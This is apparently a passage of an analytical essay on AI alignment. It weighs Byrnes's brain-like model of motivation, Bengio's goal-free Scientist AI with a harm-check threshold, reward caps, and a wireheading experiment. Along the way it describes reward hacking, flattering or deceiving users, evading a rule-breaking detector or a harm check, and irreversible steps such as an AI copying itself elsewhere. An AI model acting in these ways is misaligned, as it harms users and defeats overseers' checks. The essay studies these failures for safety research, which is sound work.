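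For most social motives, nobody has specified the innate signals. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes says his examples illustrate the kinds of algorithm researchers should look for and aren't meant to be complete or accurate. He has since worked out some cases in more detail, including laughter. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is basically safe, as when another animal bats at it in play. An assessor could then extend the reaction from tickling and peekaboo to jokes. Researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats, which supports the innate part of this account but not the extension to jokes.

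The theory allows hundreds of possible signals, so it could explain almost any motive by adding another one. The free-energy principle has a similar weakness. Byrnes does accept one real restriction, which is that innate circuits must be able to use a signal without understanding the world. A social instinct can therefore respond to what somebody seems to feel but not directly to what they see. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that fact. A social reaction present from birth that depended on such facts would count against the model.

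Another objection is that the cortex may not start untrained. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think it has built-in modules. Newborn opossums climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat, which seems complicated for a simple reflex. Byrnes replies that following a smell and changing direction at obstacles might be enough. He also cites a report that infant rats suckled normally after surgeons removed their cortex. He adds that his main conclusions would hold even if some assessors began with useful connections, because nearly all the information in an adult's learning subsystem would still come from experience. This is a reasonable defence if the innate biases are small, but not if the cortex has the detailed modules Pinker has in mind.

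Some skills that look innate may come from culture. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes calls these "cognitive gadgets". A reader suggested to Byrnes that infants might absorb object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, from the people around them, and kindness too. Byrnes was sceptical about object permanence, citing a study of chicks that behaved as if they had it though they had never met another animal. He also argued that because people can always choose to be unkind, kindness can't simply be an assumption they absorb, and they must want to be kind. He traces such wants to innate rewards, including those that make people want to imitate someone they admire.

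Byrnes's reply is stronger for motives than for skills. The chick study doesn't show how human infants learn, but his model doesn't depend on that, since a cortex that learns by prediction could pick up many skills from the surrounding culture. The important disagreement is whether culture can create new motives or only attach existing ones to new things. If culture can create new motives, innate signals would explain less of human social behaviour than Byrnes believes.

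Even if the model is correct about the brain, it could also have little relevance to the AI systems that people build. Marblestone notes that many AI researchers expect sufficiently large language models to manage without continuous learning or a separate world model. If they are right, he says, Byrnes's work has little to contribute to AI safety. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of general intelligence and researchers to converge on a more brain-like design, with a continuously learning system and a hard-coded source of rewards. Dreamer has simple versions of both, since it learns a world model and receives rewards that engineers specified. But its success at games and robot control doesn't show that more general systems must work the same way.

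## Whether separate objectives would make an AI safer

The fifth premise of the argument for AI is that separate objectives would make an AI's motives easier to set. This could be true because a part that learns only to predict might never acquire goals, because limited objectives might restrain one another, or because engineers might find it easier to write and check motives one at a time. Only the last reason depends much on Byrnes's model of the brain, so the other two could hold even if he is wrong.

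### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio leads work on Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions about the world without trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world, and that taking away any one of these would remove most of the risk. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only actions would be to report probabilities.

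In their account, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Training a predictor on the logarithmic loss that language models use doesn't create such a preference. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days like today. A forecaster that gives rain a probability of $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.3 \log q - 0.7 \log (1 - q)$$

The expected loss is lowest at $q = 0.3$, so the best forecast is the true frequency. If an engineer counted the loss on rainy days twice, the best forecast would rise to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Bengio and colleagues would say that a forecaster trained this way has a preference, because its training treats the two outcomes differently for no reason found in the data.

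A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, because depositors stay calm, and a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%, because they rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts would be accurate. But the forecaster's average loss would be about 0.20 for the 5% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast, so a forecaster trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to publish 99% and cause the panic.

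Bengio and colleagues propose two main defences against this. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so its answers could never affect its training. Users could also ask what would happen in a hypothetical world where nobody sees the answer. However, if the hypothetical contradicts what the system has learned, there may be no single correct probability, and the system could give almost any answer without being wrong.

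Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that a language model trained to imitate human text will also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Their predictor would instead learn from records of who said what, and would treat the truth of each statement as a separate unknown. For example, the data might record that a restaurant's owner called it the best in town. The predictor would then estimate how good the restaurant is, allowing for owners' tendency to praise their own restaurants.

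They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the system's safety checks, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training rewards it. Suppose, for simplicity, that harm requires 20 particular errors, each with a one-in-ten chance. The chance of all 20 is $10^{-20}$ if the errors are independent, but could be as high as one in ten if they all come from one gap in the data.

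The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Its assumptions are also still hard to check, because the paper gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for turning raw text into records of who said what.

Separate objectives alone don't meet the conditions of this argument. In Dreamer, the world model's predictions guide the actor, whose choices determine what data the world model learns from next. Bengio and colleagues want to rule out this kind of loop, in which a predictor's outputs shape its own training. Giving the predictor its own loss and blocking every gradient from the actor would not remove the loop.

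### An actor that uses the predictor

A predictor without goals can become part of a system that has them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, then have another program carry out the answers. This program would only need to list the possible actions, query Scientist AI for the probability that each would achieve the goal, and take the action with the highest probability.

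Suppose a dealer uses such a program to sell a car with a hidden fault. The predictor gives a 60% chance of a sale if the advertisement mentions the fault and 90% if it doesn't. Both predictions are unbiased, but the program leaves the fault out because that makes a sale more likely.

Asking directly for a plan carries a similar risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that picking plans likely to succeed might have much the same effect as maximising a reward. The plans could then include dangerous intermediate steps, such as gaining power, even though nobody wrote a reward function.

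Their proposed safeguard is to use the predictor as a check on actions and answers. In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, $p_1$, and if it withholds the answer, $p_0$. The system withholds the answer if

$$\log \frac{p_1}{1 - p_1} - \log \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set. For example, if the probability of harm is 5% with the answer and 1% without it, the difference is about 1.65. A threshold of 1 would block the answer, and a threshold of 2 would let it through.

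This check is more likely to let a harmful plan through when the actor considers more plans. Suppose the predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in a thousand. If the actor considers 10,000 harmful plans, about ten will pass, and the actor will choose one of them if it achieves the goal better than the safe plans do. Bengio and colleagues say the check must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A more capable check should make these errors rarer but won't eliminate them.

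Training one part of an AI only to predict could therefore give people a source of honest advice and a useful check on other systems. People would still have to decide what the part that acts should pursue, which is the harder problem in setting an AI's motives.

### Several objectives and a cap

The plans that slip past the check are an example of proxy failure, in which a measure stops tracking its goal once something optimises the measure hard. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the brain protects itself against this by having many goals. The hypothalamus contains separate circuits for needs such as eating, drinking and mating, and the striatum arbitrates between goals. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, but the goals track fitness better when they are in balance than when the animal pursues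 one to excess.

To see what balance requires, suppose that customers score an AI assistant's answers for how much they like them, and experts score the same answers for accuracy. An honest answer scores 1 with both groups, while a flattering, false answer scores 10 with customers and −1 with experts.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1 and 1 | 10 and −1 |
| Plain sum | 2 | 9 |
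| Sum with each score capped at 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the plain sum, the assistant flatters. If no score can count for more than 1, it gives the honest answer.

The cap is what makes the assistant choose honesty, and the number of modules makes no difference. If the assistant had a separate learner for each score and added up their values without a cap, it would still choose flattery by 9 to 2. A single learner trained on the capped sum would choose honesty. The experts' score is also needed, because without it the two answers would tie at 1, but it can be one term in a single reward.

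The cap also has to be low enough. With a cap of $c$, the flattering answer scores $c - 1$, so it beats the honest answer again if $c$ is above 3. No cap helps against an answer that fools both the customers and the experts, because its capped total is at least as high as the honest answer's.

Many of an animal's needs have something like a cap. Food, for example, is worth less to an animal that has just eaten. This fits Hamidi and Deacon's view that some needs are limits, and it may explain much of the protection that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues attribute to diversity.

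The paper is a commentary on other researchers' work and reports no experiments. It also describes addiction as getting stuck on a single goal, which is a case where the protection fails. People with addictions have many other goals and a body that can be full or rested, but a drug can act on the reward signal directly. An AI that could set its own reward signal might have the same problem, even if the reward had a cap.

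### Tampering with a bounded reward

Pihlakas and Pyykkö proposed simple grid-world benchmarks built around bounded objectives and needs with set points. The idea is that an agent with a bounded objective has less incentive to take extreme actions. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a bound also protects a reward from tampering.

In the main task, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal quickly earned a reward close to 1. The agent also had three needs, which were to see new views, to pick things up and to open things. The needs grew over time, and the agent earned a reward whenever it reduced the drive

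$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$$

Each need $h_i$ lay between 0 and 1 and started at 0.5, so the drive started at 0.75. As with Dulberg and colleagues' drive, the total reward can't exceed the drive's starting value, so an agent that ignored the goal could earn at most 0.75 in an episode.

Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that reset all three needs to 0. Using it is a form of wireheading, in which an agent triggers its own reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. The best policy would use this action once or twice and still reach the goal. On 200 layouts of the main task, that policy earned at least 1.46, about twice as much as any policy that didn't reach the goal.

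The agents, trained with PPO, didn't find that policy. The table gives the number of training runs in which they learned to solve each task reliably.

| | Without the reset action | With the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Key, locked door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents' choices stayed close to random, and they hadn't learned an exploit. In one setting they used the reset action on only 6% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. This may be because opening the door relieved almost nothing when the needs were already near 0, so the agents lost the extra reward that would have led them towards the goal.

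In one set of 20 runs, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved the task 11 times. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but also adding the reset action, which let the agent satisfy the needs directly, lowered it to 1. The signal that had helped learning was now worse than no signal. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action brought the number back to 20, while a penalty of 0.01 brought it only to 3.

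The bound did help against a different exploit, in which an agent keeps repeating a rewarded action. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for each event, such as picking something up, agents in all 20 runs learned to pick up and drop the key about 297 times per episode. With the bounded reward and the same training settings, no agent did this. But when the training procedure also rescaled the learning signals in each batch, a common option in PPO, agents in 9 of 20 runs at one rate of need growth still repeated the action. In the cases Metoyer examined, the repetition reduced their reward.

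A cap therefore limits how much an exploit is worth, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best policy. The experiment used one learner with one summed reward, so it doesn't show how separate learners would behave. If each need had its own learner, all of those learners would also favour the reset action when the needs were high. A separate learner for the goal might still learn the task, because relieving the needs wouldn't affect its reward. Researchers could test this in the same grid.

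### Designing a steering subsystem

Byrnes hopes that engineers could write the innate part of a brain-like AI so that it develops motives to help other people and treat them well. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he compares this with evolution, which could influence human behaviour only in two steps, by selecting innate drives that then shaped what people came to want. Engineers would write the drives themselves, so they would have only one step to get right.

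He also thinks the code for the drives may be fairly short. In his view, the human genome produces compassion and the wish to follow norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. If neuroscientists could work out what those lines do, engineers might be able to write something similar.

In Asterisk, Marblestone suggests looking for them by comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He connects this with the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had become more optimistic because maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence its much more capable mother. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's model could turn this "wacky-sounding idea" into a speculative research programme.

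Separate signals might also be easier to inspect. Suppose a critic gives a plan a total value of 3. The plan might be worth 3 to the user and harm nobody, or it might be worth 10 to the user and do 7 units of harm to somebody else. If the system had a thought assessor for each signal, an engineer could tell these plans apart and reject the harmful one. But the assessors learn from experience, so their readings could be wrong for plans unlike any the system has tried.

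### Byrnes's reasons for pessimism

Byrnes expects the source code of a future AI to have a space for the reward function, which would set the AI's drives, but he says nobody knows what to put there so that the AI won't try to kill everyone. An AI learns from what the code rewards, even if that isn't what the engineers intended. For example, one program that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

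An alternative is to train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use its output as the reward. Byrnes expects this to fail because an AI that avoids doing bad things would get the same reward as one that avoids getting caught. He thinks human compassion depends on a reward that responds to a person's thoughts as well as their behaviour. Nobody has written such a reward for an AI, and working out how is one of his main research interests.

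He also thinks that a brain-like AI would by default be more dangerous than today's language models, which counts against the fifth premise. A language model learns to write what people would write in similar circumstances. Kind behaviour in human text usually doesn't hide a plan, so he thinks the model's kind behaviour usually doesn't either.

A brain-like learner wouldn't copy people this way. Suppose it sees a man queue for ice cream. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream, which is useful if it already wants some. But seeing him doesn't make it want to join the queue or care about him. Any concern for people would have to come from its reward function.

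Bengio and colleagues also think that language models pick up human motives from text, but they emphasise the dangerous ones. Both could be right, since people write about kindness and about self-preservation. If Byrnes is right, replacing next-token prediction with brain-like objectives would discard something that now helps make AI systems safe. He adds that this advantage may shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which selects for success by any means. His comparison is theoretical, because the brain-like AI he expects doesn't exist yet.

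Byrnes also argues that the fixed cost module in LeCun's proposed system would not solve the alignment problem. Engineers would still need to write a cost that made the system care about people, and the critic would still have to predict that cost correctly in situations it had never encountered.

### Risks that come from dividing a system

An actor can exploit mistakes in its critic. Suppose an actor compares 100 plans, all with a true value of 0, and the critic's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 3.9, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate larger. A stop-gradient prevents the actor's training from changing the critic, but the actor can still find plans that the critic overrates.

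If the system keeps learning, carrying out a bad plan will normally correct the critic. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes identifies two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, such as changing the reward function or sending a copy of the AI to another computer, so the correction comes too late. An agent can also avoid the experience that would change its mind, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted.

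Modules can also work against each other. Suppose developers train one module to complete tasks and another to detect rule-breaking, and penalize the task module whenever the detector flags a violation. The task module can reduce its penalties by following the rules or by breaking them in ways the detector misses. The two halves of a generative adversarial network conflict in the same way. Some developers, including OpenAI, separate training pressures in a related way by hiding a language model's written reasoning from the graders that score its answers.

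Even if every module has a good objective, the arbitration step may give one of them too little weight. Suppose a plan would complete a task by deceiving a user. The task module scores the plan at 3, and a module for the user's welfare scores it at −5. With equal weights, the total is −2, so the system does nothing, which scores 0. If the welfare module has only half the weight, the total becomes 0.5 and the system deceives the user.

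If the arbitrator learned its weights from the number of tasks completed, training would tend to lower the welfare module's weight. Completing tasks would then be the system's real objective. An engineer who inspected the welfare module would find nothing wrong, because it would still penalize the deception as strongly as before.

Engineers could set the weights by hand, as van Seijen and colleagues did for Ms. Pac-Man, but they would have to decide how much each motive should count in every kind of situation. A fixed rule can also produce behaviour that achieves none of the modules' objectives, as when the agent waits forever between two rewards.
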